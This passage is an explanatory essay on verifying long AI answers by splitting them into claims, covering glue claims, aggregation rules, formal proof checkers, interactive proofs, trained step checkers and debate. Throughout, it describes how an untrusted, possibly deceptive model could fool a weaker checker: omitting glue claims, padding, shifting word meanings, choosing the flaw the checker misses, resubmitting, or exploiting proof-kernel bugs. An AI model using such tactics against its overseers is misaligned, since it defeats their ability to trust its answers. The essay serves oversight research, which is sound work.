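# Who splits the answer: decomposition chosen by the answering model or by the checker

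## What is a split answer, and who can do the splitting?

Splitting an answer, or decomposing it, means dividing it into pieces, which are short claims or steps that the checker can settle one at a time. This helps because language models produce long answers, such as reports, proofs and records of work on a piece of software, that the people relying on them often cannot judge as a whole. The answering model, or prover, may be untrustworthy, meaning it may argue for a false answer as skilfully as for a true one. The checker, or verifier, is weaker but trusted, and decides whether to accept the answer. It can be a person, a smaller model or an ordinary computer program. The decomposer is whoever or whatever produces the pieces.

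Four fields deal with split answers. In debate between AI systems, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. In the version that Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, the models state sets of claims and then pursue one claim at a time. Fact-checkers of long answers extract the separate factual claims and look each one up. Others grade each step of a model's reasoning, and the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) gives a common standard, that a step is valid if it follows from the steps before it. In formal proof, a program called a proof assistant checks every inference and accepts only those allowed by the rules of a logic, though the theorem it certifies may not match the original claim in ordinary words.

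### An invented invoice

Here is a made-up case. A model reads an invoice and answers, "this invoice comes to less than 1,000 pounds." In support it gives three prices. As a claim tree, the answer looks like this:

- Root: this invoice comes to less than 1,000 pounds.
  - Piece: the desk costs 420 pounds.
  - Piece: the chair costs 180 pounds.
  - Piece: the lamp costs 45 pounds.
  - Glue claim: these are all the items, so the total is 645 pounds.
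- Aggregation rule: accept the root only if every claim beneath it holds.

The glue claim is the claim, often unstated, that the pieces together establish the answer. Suppose the invoice has a fourth line, a monitor at 390 pounds. The three prices are still right, but the invoice comes to 1,035 pounds. Only the glue claim is false, and a checker who verifies only the listed prices will miss the error. The checker can easily catch it by counting the lines on the invoice and comparing the count with the number of pieces.

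Safety engineers know this gap well because they build assurance cases, which are trees of claims and evidence arguing that a system has some property, such as reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call the glue claim a "side claim" and ask for evidence for it, as for any other claim. A step that runs through a list needs evidence that the list is complete and that the parent claim distributes over the items. The second condition is easy to overlook, for example when a delivery charge or surcharge applies to the whole order and belongs to no single item. Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, define a case as supported when the evidence is adequate for each claim it is attached to and every split is sound, meaning that the subclaims imply the parent.

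In practice people leave side claims out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) omits them for conciseness and warns that a real application would have to state and justify them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking unfinished arguments with a dummy side claim that reads "something missing here", with no evidence under it, so that the gap stays visible.

A step boundary is where one piece ends and the next begins, and terms, cases and assumptions have to stay the same across it. If the list in the example were complete and its prices added up to 900 pounds before VAT at 20 per cent, the sum payable would be 1,080 pounds. Each piece would be true, but "costs" would mean the price before VAT in the pieces and the sum payable in the root. The checker can catch this by requiring each piece to state its own terms ("420 pounds before VAT") and then comparing the pieces with the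 root.

A true answer can also be split into steps that don't follow from the premises they name. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) tests written derivations step by step. In one of them, a step reaches the true conclusion that some German politician sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The step names the premise that gives the two memberships but omits the one that says the man was a German politician. A checker would miss this omission if it tested the step against the whole problem instead of only the premise the step names.

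Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, see no natural stopping point for splitting a sentence into smaller claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, and then further into claims such as "California exists".

Any split, fine or coarse, can be judged by its coverage, which is the share of the answer's assertions that appear in some checked piece. Coverage compares the pieces with the answer, not with the invoice. Suppose the invoice lists a desk, a chair, a lamp and a monitor, and the answer reads "the desk costs 420, the chair 180, the lamp 45, and that is everything". A split into three prices omits the false assertion that the list is complete, and comparing the pieces with the answer's text reveals the gap. If the answer never mentions completeness, the three prices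 cover all the support it offers, and only checking the invoice reveals that the monitor is missing.

Small engineering decisions can also reduce coverage. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) allows up to four claims per sentence but at most ten per answer, so a thirty-sentence answer can yield no more claims than a three-sentence one.

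The aggregation rule combines the verdicts on the pieces into one verdict on the answer. Suppose the checker gives its verdicts as probabilities and assigns 0.99 to each price. After counting the lines, it assigns 0.10 to the glue claim.

| Rule | Glue claim left off the list | Glue claim on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Product | 0.97 | 0.10 |

No aggregation rule can make up for a split that omits the glue claim. If the split includes that claim, the answer fails under the minimum or the product of the claim scores, but their mean would still pass a lenient threshold.

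Researchers use all three. FActScore measures factual accuracy with a mean, the share of extracted facts that a knowledge source supports. Lage and Ostermann (2025) note in *OpenFActScore*, their open-source version, that it does not measure recall, so a biography's score does not suffer when it leaves out awkward facts. Catching those omissions requires a list of facts drawn from the source. Ought (2020), a research non-profit, used a weakest-link rule in an experiment on claims about film reviews, rejecting the whole tree if judges thought a single step was likely invalid. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) writes a similar rule into a checker's prompt but counts only "material" subclaims, which leaves the checker to decide what is material.

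King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, estimate whether an AI agent has completed its task by multiplying the probabilities of subclaims. This requires the subclaims to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the parent claim. Joint sufficiency is the same as the glue claim. The invoice's subclaims are not all necessary, since a desk at 425 pounds would make one false and leave the root claim true, so multiplying would score that answer too low. King and colleagues also assume that the subclaims are independent given the record of the run, which they call an approximation.

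Multiplying the confidence in each part of an answer, or combining it by a similar rule, requires high confidence in every part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Each of the fragment's seven components needed about 99.3 per cent confidence for the fragment to reach 95 per cent.

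### Four arrangements

Splitting an answer is worthwhile when checking the whole takes more attention or knowledge than the checker has, but checking each part does not. A four-line invoice doesn't need a claim tree. The running example in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) is a conference organiser reviewing a schedule proposed by a model. The paper notes that comparing two schedule entries is easy, while verifying a long proof in one pass may be more than the reviewer can manage. Splitting also helps the checker locate problems. In King and colleagues' trees, a low overall score can be traced to the particular claim that lowered it.

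Each additional check improves soundness, the guarantee that a false answer rarely passes, whatever the answering model does. But it also gives a true answer another chance to fail, because the checker might make a mistake or the model might reply poorly. This weakens completeness, the guarantee that a true answer, honestly argued, usually passes.

In the simplest arrangement, the answering model splits its own answer as it writes. The three prices were produced this way, as are the numbered steps in a model's reasoning and the claims a debater puts to a judge. This adds almost no work, and the model is well placed to know how the parts of its answer fit together. But the model also decides which lines of the invoice become pieces, so protection against a missing monitor has to come from outside its list, for instance from the checker's own count.

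A separate decomposer can divide the answer after the answering model has finished it. In FActScore, one model extracts facts and another judges them. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), a "Clerk" agent extracts the claims and filters out those that can't be fact-checked, and King and colleagues have a model build the claim tree from the complete record of an agent's run. The answering model no longer writes the list, but the decomposer adds errors of its own. If the answer prices the desk at 4,200 pounds and the decomposer silently corrects this to 420, the checker passes a piece that the answer never asserted. *Decomposed Entailment* guards against this by telling the decomposer to extract claims exactly as they stand in the answer, including implausible and contradictory ones, and anyone can compare a piece with its source sentence afterwards. The decomposer cannot extract the monitor, because the answer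 never mentions it, and the omission is found only if somebody writes out the glue claim and checks it against the invoice.

The checker can also supply a template for the answering model to fill in. An invoice template might ask for the number of lines, then the item and price on each, then the total. This makes the glue claim explicit, because a model that leaves out the monitor now has to write "three lines" about an invoice that has four. *PLACIDUS* (2024), a work on assurance cases, defines an argument template as a method of dividing a goal into subgoals by a predefined construction. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend templates that have already been analysed, including their side conditions.

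*GANDR* (2026), a system for answering legal questions, requires each answer to contain five labelled blocks: conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion again. A parser that uses no language model checks that the blocks come in this order and that neither conclusion is empty. This template enforces only form, so an answer with an invented rule in the rule block passes. To catch such answers, a second test requires every cited rule to appear in the passages the system retrieved, and one fabricated citation fails the answer.

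Finally, a mechanical rule can split the answer without any judgement, for example at every full stop or line break. No model can override the rule, but the answering model still affects the split because it decides where the full stops go. "The chairs cost 180 pounds. Each." becomes two pieces, and the first is misleading if there are four chairs. Showing the judge the neighbouring sentences fixes this. Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, Claimify, first uses a standard tool to divide the answer into sentences, joining any fragment shorter than five characters to the sentence after it. A language model that can see the surrounding sentences then splits the text further. Claimify is therefore one of many systems that mix methods, in its case a mechanical rule and a separate decomposer.

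It matters a good deal what the rule splits. Making each printed line of the invoice a separate piece would have revealed the monitor immediately, which splitting the answer into sentences will never do.

### Picking the pieces and judging them

People tend to confuse who splits an answer with who picks the pieces to check and who judges them. Ought's experiment separated these roles. One expert wrote the root claim and the tree, and another added quotations meant to undermine it. Other participants judged the steps in isolation, with at least four judgements per step. Nobody had to pick which steps to check, because the judges covered all of them. Some judged the glue claim by itself, rating how likely the root claim was if the subclaims were true. The prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* has one model divide the claim, weigh the evidence for each subclaim and apply the final rule. If the model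 overlooks a subclaim, that subclaim never gets judged, and noticing the omission would take a second, independent split.

Who picks the pieces to check matters when the checker cannot check them all. An answering model that may choose which price the checker looks up can always offer a correct one. In Barnes and Christiano's debates, the debaters choose which claim to pursue but lose a little of their score for it. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the organiser lists every requirement for a schedule without clashes before the dialogue with the model begins, and each round checks one requirement drawn at random. If the list has *J* entries, a schedule with a clash fails any given check with probability at least 1/*J*, however the model replies, so the chance of a false pass (the checker accepting something false) is at most 1 − 1/*J* in one round.

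That is weak protection when the list is long. With 50 requirements and one clash, a checker needs 149 random draws to bring the chance of accepting a false answer below 5 per cent (0.98 to the power 149 is about 0.049), which is more work than checking all 50 once. Random drawing saves work when a false answer has to contain many false pieces. The method also depends on the list being complete. A checker who draws from the model's own three prices will pass the invoice no matter how many draws they make.

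So an untrusted author who chooses the split can determine much of the verdict without stating any false piece. The crudest way is to leave out the monitor. The author could also choose pieces that the checker cannot settle, such as "the items delivered before noon cost less than 500 pounds" on an invoice that gives no delivery times. The checker can defend against this by refusing any piece it cannot settle from the invoice and asking for another split. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) makes it a requirement for debate that a dishonest debater should not be able to win by dividing an easy problem into hard ones.

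Padding can inflate a mean score. Adding twenty trivial truths to the invoice list, such as "the desk is on the invoice" and "the lamp is on the invoice", raises the score in the table from 0.77 to 0.96, even though the glue claim is still judged at 0.10. To catch padding, the checker removes each piece in turn and tests whether the root loses any support.

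## When is it safe to let an untrusted model choose the split?

Formal proof is the clearest case where an untrusted model can safely choose the split. The model picks every lemma, or intermediate result, and may take any route to the theorem and add any amount of padding. A false theorem still cannot pass, because a small program checks each inference and checks that the lemmas together prove the theorem. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the proof assistant Lean as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The kernel is this checking program, and a proof term is a complete proof written out as data.

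### Models that choose the lemmas

In *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses the lemmas in proofs that cryptographic schemes are secure. Each proof goes through a series of "games", small programs in which an attacker tries to break the scheme. Each game differs slightly from the one before, and the lemmas bound how much the attacker's chance of winning can change between games. A human cryptographer writes the definitions and the final theorem. A model then invents the games and lemmas, and other agents try to prove each lemma in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography.

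The model that invents the lemmas may not alter the final theorem or the supplied definitions, and it may add new declarations only in a marked region of the file. EasyCrypt replays the whole file at the end, and the proof counts as finished only if it contains no "admit", a placeholder that lets a lemma be used without proof. Earlier, with an admit under every lemma, EasyCrypt can check whether the lemmas would yield the theorem if they were true. This tests the glue claim before anyone tries to prove the lemmas.

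Given only the definitions and the theorem, the system finished a proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption scheme that protects web traffic, in about 5 hours and for about $420. The experts' original proof took an estimated few person-months. The model reworked about a fifth of its lemmas after getting feedback. The first drafts of those lemmas took time and money but did not weaken the final result.

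Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, make the glue check a separate step. TLA+ is a language for specifying systems such as distributed protocols, and its proofs are trees of claims much like the invoice tree. In one example the root claim is that if whole numbers satisfy 0 < y < x and x + y + xy = 80, then x = 26. The model proposed two sub-claims: that the equation can be rewritten as (x + 1)(y + 1) = 81, and that the rewritten equation forces x to be 26. Before trying to prove either, the system asks TLAPS, the TLA+ proof checker, whether they establish the root. If the root has the form "F implies G" and the sub-claims are A and B, TLAPS has to prove

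(A ∧ B ∧ F) ⇒ G.

A claim counts as proved only if TLAPS proves it directly, or if all its sub-claims count as proved and TLAPS confirms that together they imply it.

This test can reject valid splits. TLAPS spends at most 45 seconds on each obligation by default, and it once ran out of time on a split that was valid because one sub-claim was the contrapositive of the theorem ("if not G, then not F"). The method proved 54 to 59 per cent of 93 mathematical theorems, depending on the model, and 38.5 to 50 per cent of 26 theorems about distributed protocols. A symbolic method with no language model proved 49.5 and 38.5 per cent, so the models' splits added at most about ten points on the first set and twelve on the second. These figures measure completeness, the share of true theorems that get proved. A weaker model lowers that share but doesn't let more false theorems through.

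Padding is harmless here too. In a proof that the two-digit number whose cube is 912,673 has digits adding to 16, the model included the sub-claims 97³ = 912,673 and 9 + 7 = 16, which the proof didn't need. Trivial truths raised the invoice's mean score, but in a proof they only add claims to check.

### Three conditions

Suppose the root is false. Then either a sub-claim under it is false or the glue claim joining the sub-claims to the root is false, because if they were all true, the root would be true too. If a sub-claim is false, the same reasoning applies to it. If the proof is finite, following false sub-claims down the tree always ends at a false glue claim or at a false claim with nothing beneath it, and a sound proof checker rejects both.

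The argument also works for a checker that makes mistakes. Let ε be the largest chance that the checker passes a false piece, over every piece the author could write, with glue claims counted as pieces. A false answer contains at least one false piece. If the aggregation rule rejects an answer when any piece fails, the false answer gets through only if that piece gets through, which happens with probability at most ε. The number of pieces doesn't matter, and neither does any dependence between the checker's errors. It is therefore safe to let an untrusted model choose the split when three conditions hold:

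- **Fixed root.** The checker, or someone the checker trusts, writes the statement at the root.
- **Checked glue.** The checker tests, at every level of the tree, that the pieces establish the claim above them.
- **Bounded error.** The false-pass rate is low for every piece that the author could write, including pieces that no honest author would think of.

The invoice answer that leaves out the monitor goes wrong because nothing checks that its three prices are enough to establish the total. If a proof assistant represented the invoice as a list of four lines and the root claim as a statement about their sum, the model could still prove its three prices, but it could not derive the sum from them.

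### The statement at the root

A formal proof settles only the formal statement, which may still differ from the claim in ordinary words.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes it false, since the empty set has no point where the function could attain a maximum. The third reverses the order of the quantifiers, which leaves only the claim that for every point y there is a point x where the function is at least as large. That is true of any function, because x can be y. Current translation pipelines accept all three. A reader can catch the missing condition by trying the statement on the empty set, and the reversed quantifiers by asking whether the statement would still hold for a function that isn't continuous.

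Nobody can prove the false version, so an honest author is stuck, but anyone can prove the trivial version and claim the credit. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both faults in a widely used set of competition problems. Sixteen statements could not be proved as written, and others were so simplified that a model earned full credit for an easier problem.

Translation errors may also be more common in incorrect steps, where they matter most. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' written proofs into Lean, one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched, and Lean would not compile the step until the translator had repaired it. The translator's prompt instructed it to keep the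 student's meaning even when it was wrong, but it revised each step until it compiled. A checker who sees only the Lean version therefore passes a step that the student never wrote. Translating the Lean back into words and comparing it with the original exposes the repair, such as the added transpose.

A dishonest author can create the mismatch deliberately. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can define a complicated-looking statement, name it TheRiemannHypothesis and prove it. An author can also override Lean's definition of the natural numbers, so that a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem is about something else. A Lean expert can catch both tricks by reading the statement and the definitions behind it. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn and Buzzard (2025) discuss a Lean proof that an AI system wrote for a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and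 Buzzard first asks for someone who knows these problems to confirm that the formal statement is right.

It is better for the trusted side to write the statement before any proof arrives. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends a tool called Comparator for high-risk cases. According to the tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the trusted side writes a Challenge file containing the theorem without a proof, and the untrusted side supplies a Solution file containing the same theorem with a proof. Comparator builds each file in a sandbox. It then checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both files, which prevents the trick with the natural numbers, and that the proof relies only on permitted axioms. Finally, it replays the proof through the kernel.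 The user must not compile the Solution file beforehand, because malicious code in it could alter the Challenge file.

The guarantee weakens when the trusted side leaves part of the root open. Some challenges ask the solver to fill in a definition, for example to say whether a conjecture is true or false by supplying an equivalent proposition. The solver can supply the conjecture itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself, and Comparator will accept the proof. According to Reservoir, an additional verifier, possibly a human, must therefore always check what the solver filled in.

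Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses this arrangement for 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each is written in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove it. Fifty of the statements come from a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. Epoch translated the rest automatically, and Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, reviewed each of them. Comparator alone checks the proofs, so people have to read only the 68 short statements, however long the proofs are.

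Even a short statement can be hard to read correctly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took extensive iteration to align the formal specification with the intended behaviour, even though nobody on the project was trying to mislead anyone.

Even a kernel doesn't satisfy bounded error perfectly. On 28 July 2026 the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even through Comparator. A separately written kernel called nanoda was not affected, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two independent kernels protect well against accidents, because an accidental proof is unlikely to hit a bug in both, but less well against an author who searches for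 such a proof.

### Interactive proofs

Interactive proofs, from the theory of computation, meet the same three conditions for a checker that could never read a whole proof. A powerful prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier that can make random choices. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which an honest prover always convinces the verifier of a true claim. The verifier accepts a false claim of length n with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, whatever the prover does.

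Each claim is that a logical formula is unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. A written certificate of such a claim can grow exponentially with the formula, and recent ones have approached terabytes. The prover and the checker start from the same formula, so the root claim is fixed. The prover runs an older solving method, Davis–Putnam, which turns the formula into a chain of simpler formulas, each satisfiable exactly when the previous one is. The protocol encodes these formulas as polynomials over a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers with its own arithmetic, such as the remainders after division by a prime. The prover cannot decide what counts as a piece, because the protocol prescribes the form of every message.

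A small example shows how random choices help the verifier. Suppose the protocol calls for a polynomial of degree at most 2, with arithmetic modulo 101, and the correct one is x². A dishonest prover sends x instead. The two polynomials agree only at 0 and 1, so a verifier known to test only those points would accept the lie. If the verifier instead picks a point at random after receiving the message, it has a 99/101 chance of picking one where the polynomials differ. The prover must then defend a false value at that point in the next round, and the rounds continue until the verifier can compute the remaining value itself.

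Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point of a field F with probability at most d/|F|. This bound holds for every message the prover could send, as bounded error requires, and the verifier can make it as small as it likes by using a larger field. With a thousand rounds, polynomials of degree 10 and a field of about 2 × 10¹⁸ elements, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability less than one in a hundred trillion.

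A random check of the conference schedule could easily miss a single clash, because the clash might break only one requirement. Encoding a claim as a polynomial makes a single lie detectable at nearly every point the verifier might test. A human reviewer who picks checks at random keeps the model from predicting them, but doesn't make an error show up in more of them.

Few kinds of claim have such an encoding. Czerner and colleagues had to devise a new one for Davis–Putnam because the standard ones did not fit it. In their experiments, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than one checking a conventional certificate, while the prover was slower by a nearly constant factor. But modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, so the researchers see no practical use for the protocol yet. Nobody has an encoding of this kind for a legal opinion or a research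 report.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A person or a language model usually checks prose answers, and such a checker catches some kinds of errors more reliably than others. Suppose it accepts a false piece with probability 0.1 if the error is in the arithmetic, 0.3 if it is in a definition, and 0.6 if the piece falsely claims that the listed cases are complete. These numbers are invented, but their order seems plausible.

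An untrusted model can argue that an invoice for 1,035 pounds comes to less than 1,000 by putting the flaw in the arithmetic, a definition, or the claim that the list is complete. It could list all four prices and add them up to 935 pounds, which the checker catches by redoing the sum. It could define "the invoice" as the furniture alone, leaving the monitor out as equipment, which the checker catches by comparing the definition with the question. Or it could list three prices and write "that is everything", which the checker catches by counting the lines. All three reach the same false conclusion, so the model will choose the flaw that this checker is least likely to catch.

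If the split is trusted and the flaw is equally likely to be any of the three kinds, the false-pass rate is the average of the rates for those kinds. If the split is untrusted, the false-pass rate is the highest of the three, because the model can choose the kind of flaw that the checker misses most often.

| | Rates as given | After work on completeness claims |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.1 |
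| Definition | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Completeness of cases | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Trusted split, flaw lands at random | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Adversarial split | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Better checking of completeness claims, for example by always counting the lines, helps against both kinds of author. The adversary then switches to definitions, and further work on completeness or arithmetic doesn't lower the 0.3. In the original case, perfect arithmetic checking would have reduced the average from 0.33 to 0.30 and left the maximum at 0.6.

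An untrusted author who controls the split gains the difference between the checker's average error and its worst error. A poor checker that passed every kind of false piece a third of the time would give the author nothing to gain from choosing the split. A checker that does very well on ordinary mistakes can give the author much more to gain. If eight in ten honest flaws are arithmetical and the other two kinds share the rest equally, a test on honest answers would measure a false-pass rate of 0.17, while the untrusted author would still get 0.6. The measured rate would be even lower if the test contained no incomplete lists.

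A checker that errs at random is more likely to pass a false piece if the author can resubmit after each rejection. If it passes every kind of false piece with probability 0.1, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65 per cent of the time. ShannonProver's agents can submit as many bad steps as they like, and EasyCrypt will not accept any of them as long as its own code is correct.

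Stricter checking reduces completeness. If an honest answer has 20 true pieces and the checker passes each independently with probability 0.98, all 20 pass only about 67 per cent of the time. For honest answers to pass 95 per cent of the time, the checker would have to pass each true piece with probability of about 0.997. If errors were independent, checking every piece three times and requiring three passes would reduce the 0.6 to about 0.22, but the honest answer would then pass only about 30 per cent of the time.

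Extra checks make more sense where the checker is weakest. If the 20 pieces include one completeness claim and the checker judges only that one three times, the honest answer still passes about 64 per cent of the time. The reduction to 0.22 is probably optimistic, because a model that misjudges a claim once is likely to do so again.

### Step checkers and a change of author

Many systems now use a trained model to check each step of another model's reasoning. The guarantees for such a checker usually depend on who wrote the steps it was trained on. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a checker that reads a problem and the steps so far and decides whether the latest step follows, assuming the earlier ones are correct. The paper's formalization doesn't cover whether the steps make progress towards an answer, so a chain of valid steps that never reaches the conclusion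 would pass. To catch this, the checker has to check separately that the steps answer the question.

Earlier work by Balcan and others assumed that all reasoning comes from one fixed distribution, so the mix of problems and steps is the same in use as in training. The number of training examples needed then grows with the VC dimension of the set of candidate checkers, which measures how varied their verdicts can be and is at most 19 for a million candidates. Training a checker that never passes a false step takes far more examples, and that number grows with the number of candidates itself. The guarantee that needs fewer examples holds only on average over the training distribution, and nothing ensures that an untrusted model's steps will resemble those in training.

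Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption and let the checker face an arbitrary sequence of problems and reasoning. After each one, the checker learns where the first false step was. Their guarantee limits the total number of mistakes over the whole sequence, with a separate limit on false passes, and it holds no matter who writes the steps. If no false passes are allowed, every chain of steps the checker accepts is correct, but it may have to reject many true steps. For some sets of candidate checkers, allowing one more false pass removes an arbitrarily large number of wrong rejections.

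This offers limited protection against a hostile author. Somebody has to supply the true verdict after each answer, which is the work the checker was supposed to save. The theory also assumes that one of the candidate checkers agrees with the expert on every step. Finally, a budget limits how many false passes occur but not which answers they fall on, so even three in ten thousand is unsafe if the author can arrange for one of them to fall on the answer that matters.

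Training a checker on a stored record of an expert's verdicts takes less effort than training it interactively, but Balcan and colleagues show how it can fail. In their construction, the trained checker rejects a true step that the expert would have accepted, and the model responds with a kind of step that rarely appears in the record and contains a hidden error. The checker has learned nothing about such steps and may pass them. For the same amount of data, the rate of false passes can be higher than under interactive training by a factor proportional to the VC dimension. This is a worst case built for a proof and doesn't measure any checker in use, but it requires no intent to deceive, only a model that tries something else after a rejection.

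The fix is to train the checker on the steps that the other model writes in response to it, with the expert's verdict on each step. Balcan and colleagues show that stored data can replace the expert if each problem has only a small set of correct chains of reasoning and the data contains all of them. A multiple-choice puzzle with one sensible chain might meet this condition, but an argument in ordinary prose almost certainly wouldn't, because an author can phrase and divide it correctly in very many ways.

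## Where can a flaw hide when every piece looks right?

If an answer is false and its words keep one meaning throughout, its split must contain a false piece or a false glue claim (the claim that the pieces together imply the answer). A checker can still miss the flaw if nobody has written the false claim down, if a word changes meaning between checks, or if a piece contains more than the checker can judge. There is a check for each of these problems, but some take far more work than others.

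### A missing premise or a missing case

A model answers that a lorry can safely cross a bridge because the bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the lorry weighs 38. Both pieces may be true, but the answer is false if a ten-tonne van is already on the bridge. The flaw is in the glue claim, that the pieces together imply the answer, which holds only if the bridge is otherwise empty. The checker can look for missing premises by trying to describe a situation in which every piece is true and the answer is false.

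Nothing in the pieces suggests the van, so someone still has to think of it. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public messages, found that models given only a claim and its context could often recover how readers would interpret it, but were considerably less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when that depended on omitted information. So the checker needs to see the bridge as well as the split. The misinformation detector in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) tries to fill such gaps automatically by writing out the fact an article omits, in ordinary language, and using that text to judge the article.

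An author may also state a premise that the argument needs but give no support for it. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) lists unsupported assumptions as one type of error in models' failed proofs about route-planning algorithms. Such assumptions are easier to catch because the checker can read the premise and ask for evidence. When the models worked without outside knowledge, their most frequent error was the unsupported inference, a conclusion that doesn't follow from the grounds given.

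A split into cases goes wrong when the cases leave something out. For example, an author can split the false claim that every integer has a square greater than zero into one piece about positive integers and one about negative integers. Both pieces are true, but neither covers zero, whose square is zero. The checker can write out the condition for each case and look for an item that meets none of them, starting at the boundaries.

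Overlapping cases cause an error only when the answer adds the cases up, as in a count, where an item that falls in two cases is counted twice and the total comes out too high. In a proof that something always holds, the checker just checks such an item twice.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 model-written proofs and separate fatal errors, which invalidate the whole chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or some extra justification would fix. By that distinction, a proof that omits the case of zero has a fatal error if the claim is that every square is greater than zero, but a recoverable one if the claim is that every square is at least zero. The experts read each proof to the end because the first error was not always the one that invalidated it. A checker that stops at the first error and judges it minor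 can pass a proof that has a fatal error later.

### A word that changes meaning

In 2019 a team at OpenAI ran debates between people, looking for rules under which a judge with no expertise would pick the right answer. One debater defended the correct answer honestly. The other defended a wrong one, and so played the part of an untrusted answering model, with the judge as checker. In their report on the project, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, illustrate the problem of ambiguous words with a debate about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The honest debater goes after the part of the argument that puts five of them at 10 or below, and the dishonest debater splits that claim in two:

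- Root: there are five primes up to 10.
  - Piece: there are three primes between 0 and 5.
  - Piece: there are two primes between 5 and 10.
  - Glue claim: every prime up to 10 falls in exactly one of these ranges, so the total is 3 + 2 = 5.

The primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the true total is four. A debater can reach five by splitting the range at 5 and counting 5 in both parts. If "between" includes the end points, a judge who asks about the lower range gets the correct list 2, 3, 5, and one who asks about the upper range gets the correct list 5, 7. The glue claim, which adds the two counts, also looks right to anyone who assumes the ranges don't overlap. Nobody who checks one claim at a time will notice the double count.

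The trick stops working as soon as "between" has a fixed meaning, whichever meaning the debater chooses.

| "Between" includes | Three primes between 0 and 5 | Two primes between 5 and 10 | Glue claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | False, 5 counts twice |
| Upper end only | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | True |
| Lower end only | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | True, since 10 is not prime |
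| Neither end | False (2, 3) | False (7) | False, 5 is left out |

In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The dishonest debater replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Only 7 fits, so the honest debater challenges the piece about the upper range, and the judge can settle that by listing a few numbers. If the dishonest debater had included both ends, the honest one would have challenged the glue claim instead.

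Barnes told Filan (2021), in a podcast interview, that the problem of hidden flaws first came up in debates about physics. The question concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over.

A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and losing some air hardly changes the weight, so the total displacement stays the same and the water doesn't spill. But more of the ice ends up below the waterline, because it sinks into the space the bubble used to fill. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't raise the water level. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would raise the water, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could say he meant the ice when the honest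 one challenged the increase, and the whole object when the honest one challenged the spilling.

Each side had 250 characters per round to make its argument, which left little room to point out the switch. The honest debater's attempts to do so did not work reliably. The judge couldn't rule against whoever was ambiguous, because honest debaters say ambiguous things too.

Longer definitions help only up to a point. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a computation whose state at any moment is too large to describe to the judge. A dishonest debater gives a vague description of the state halfway through. Many readings of it may fit the first half of the computation and many may fit the second, even if none fits both, so the dishonest debater can choose a reading that fits whichever half the honest debater challenges.

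### Cross-examination

Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might use, but there were far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that has no information about what happened later, which the team called cross-examination. The system saves a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later and quote its answers to the judge. Since the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, it cannot pick whichever meaning is convenient.

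In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air:

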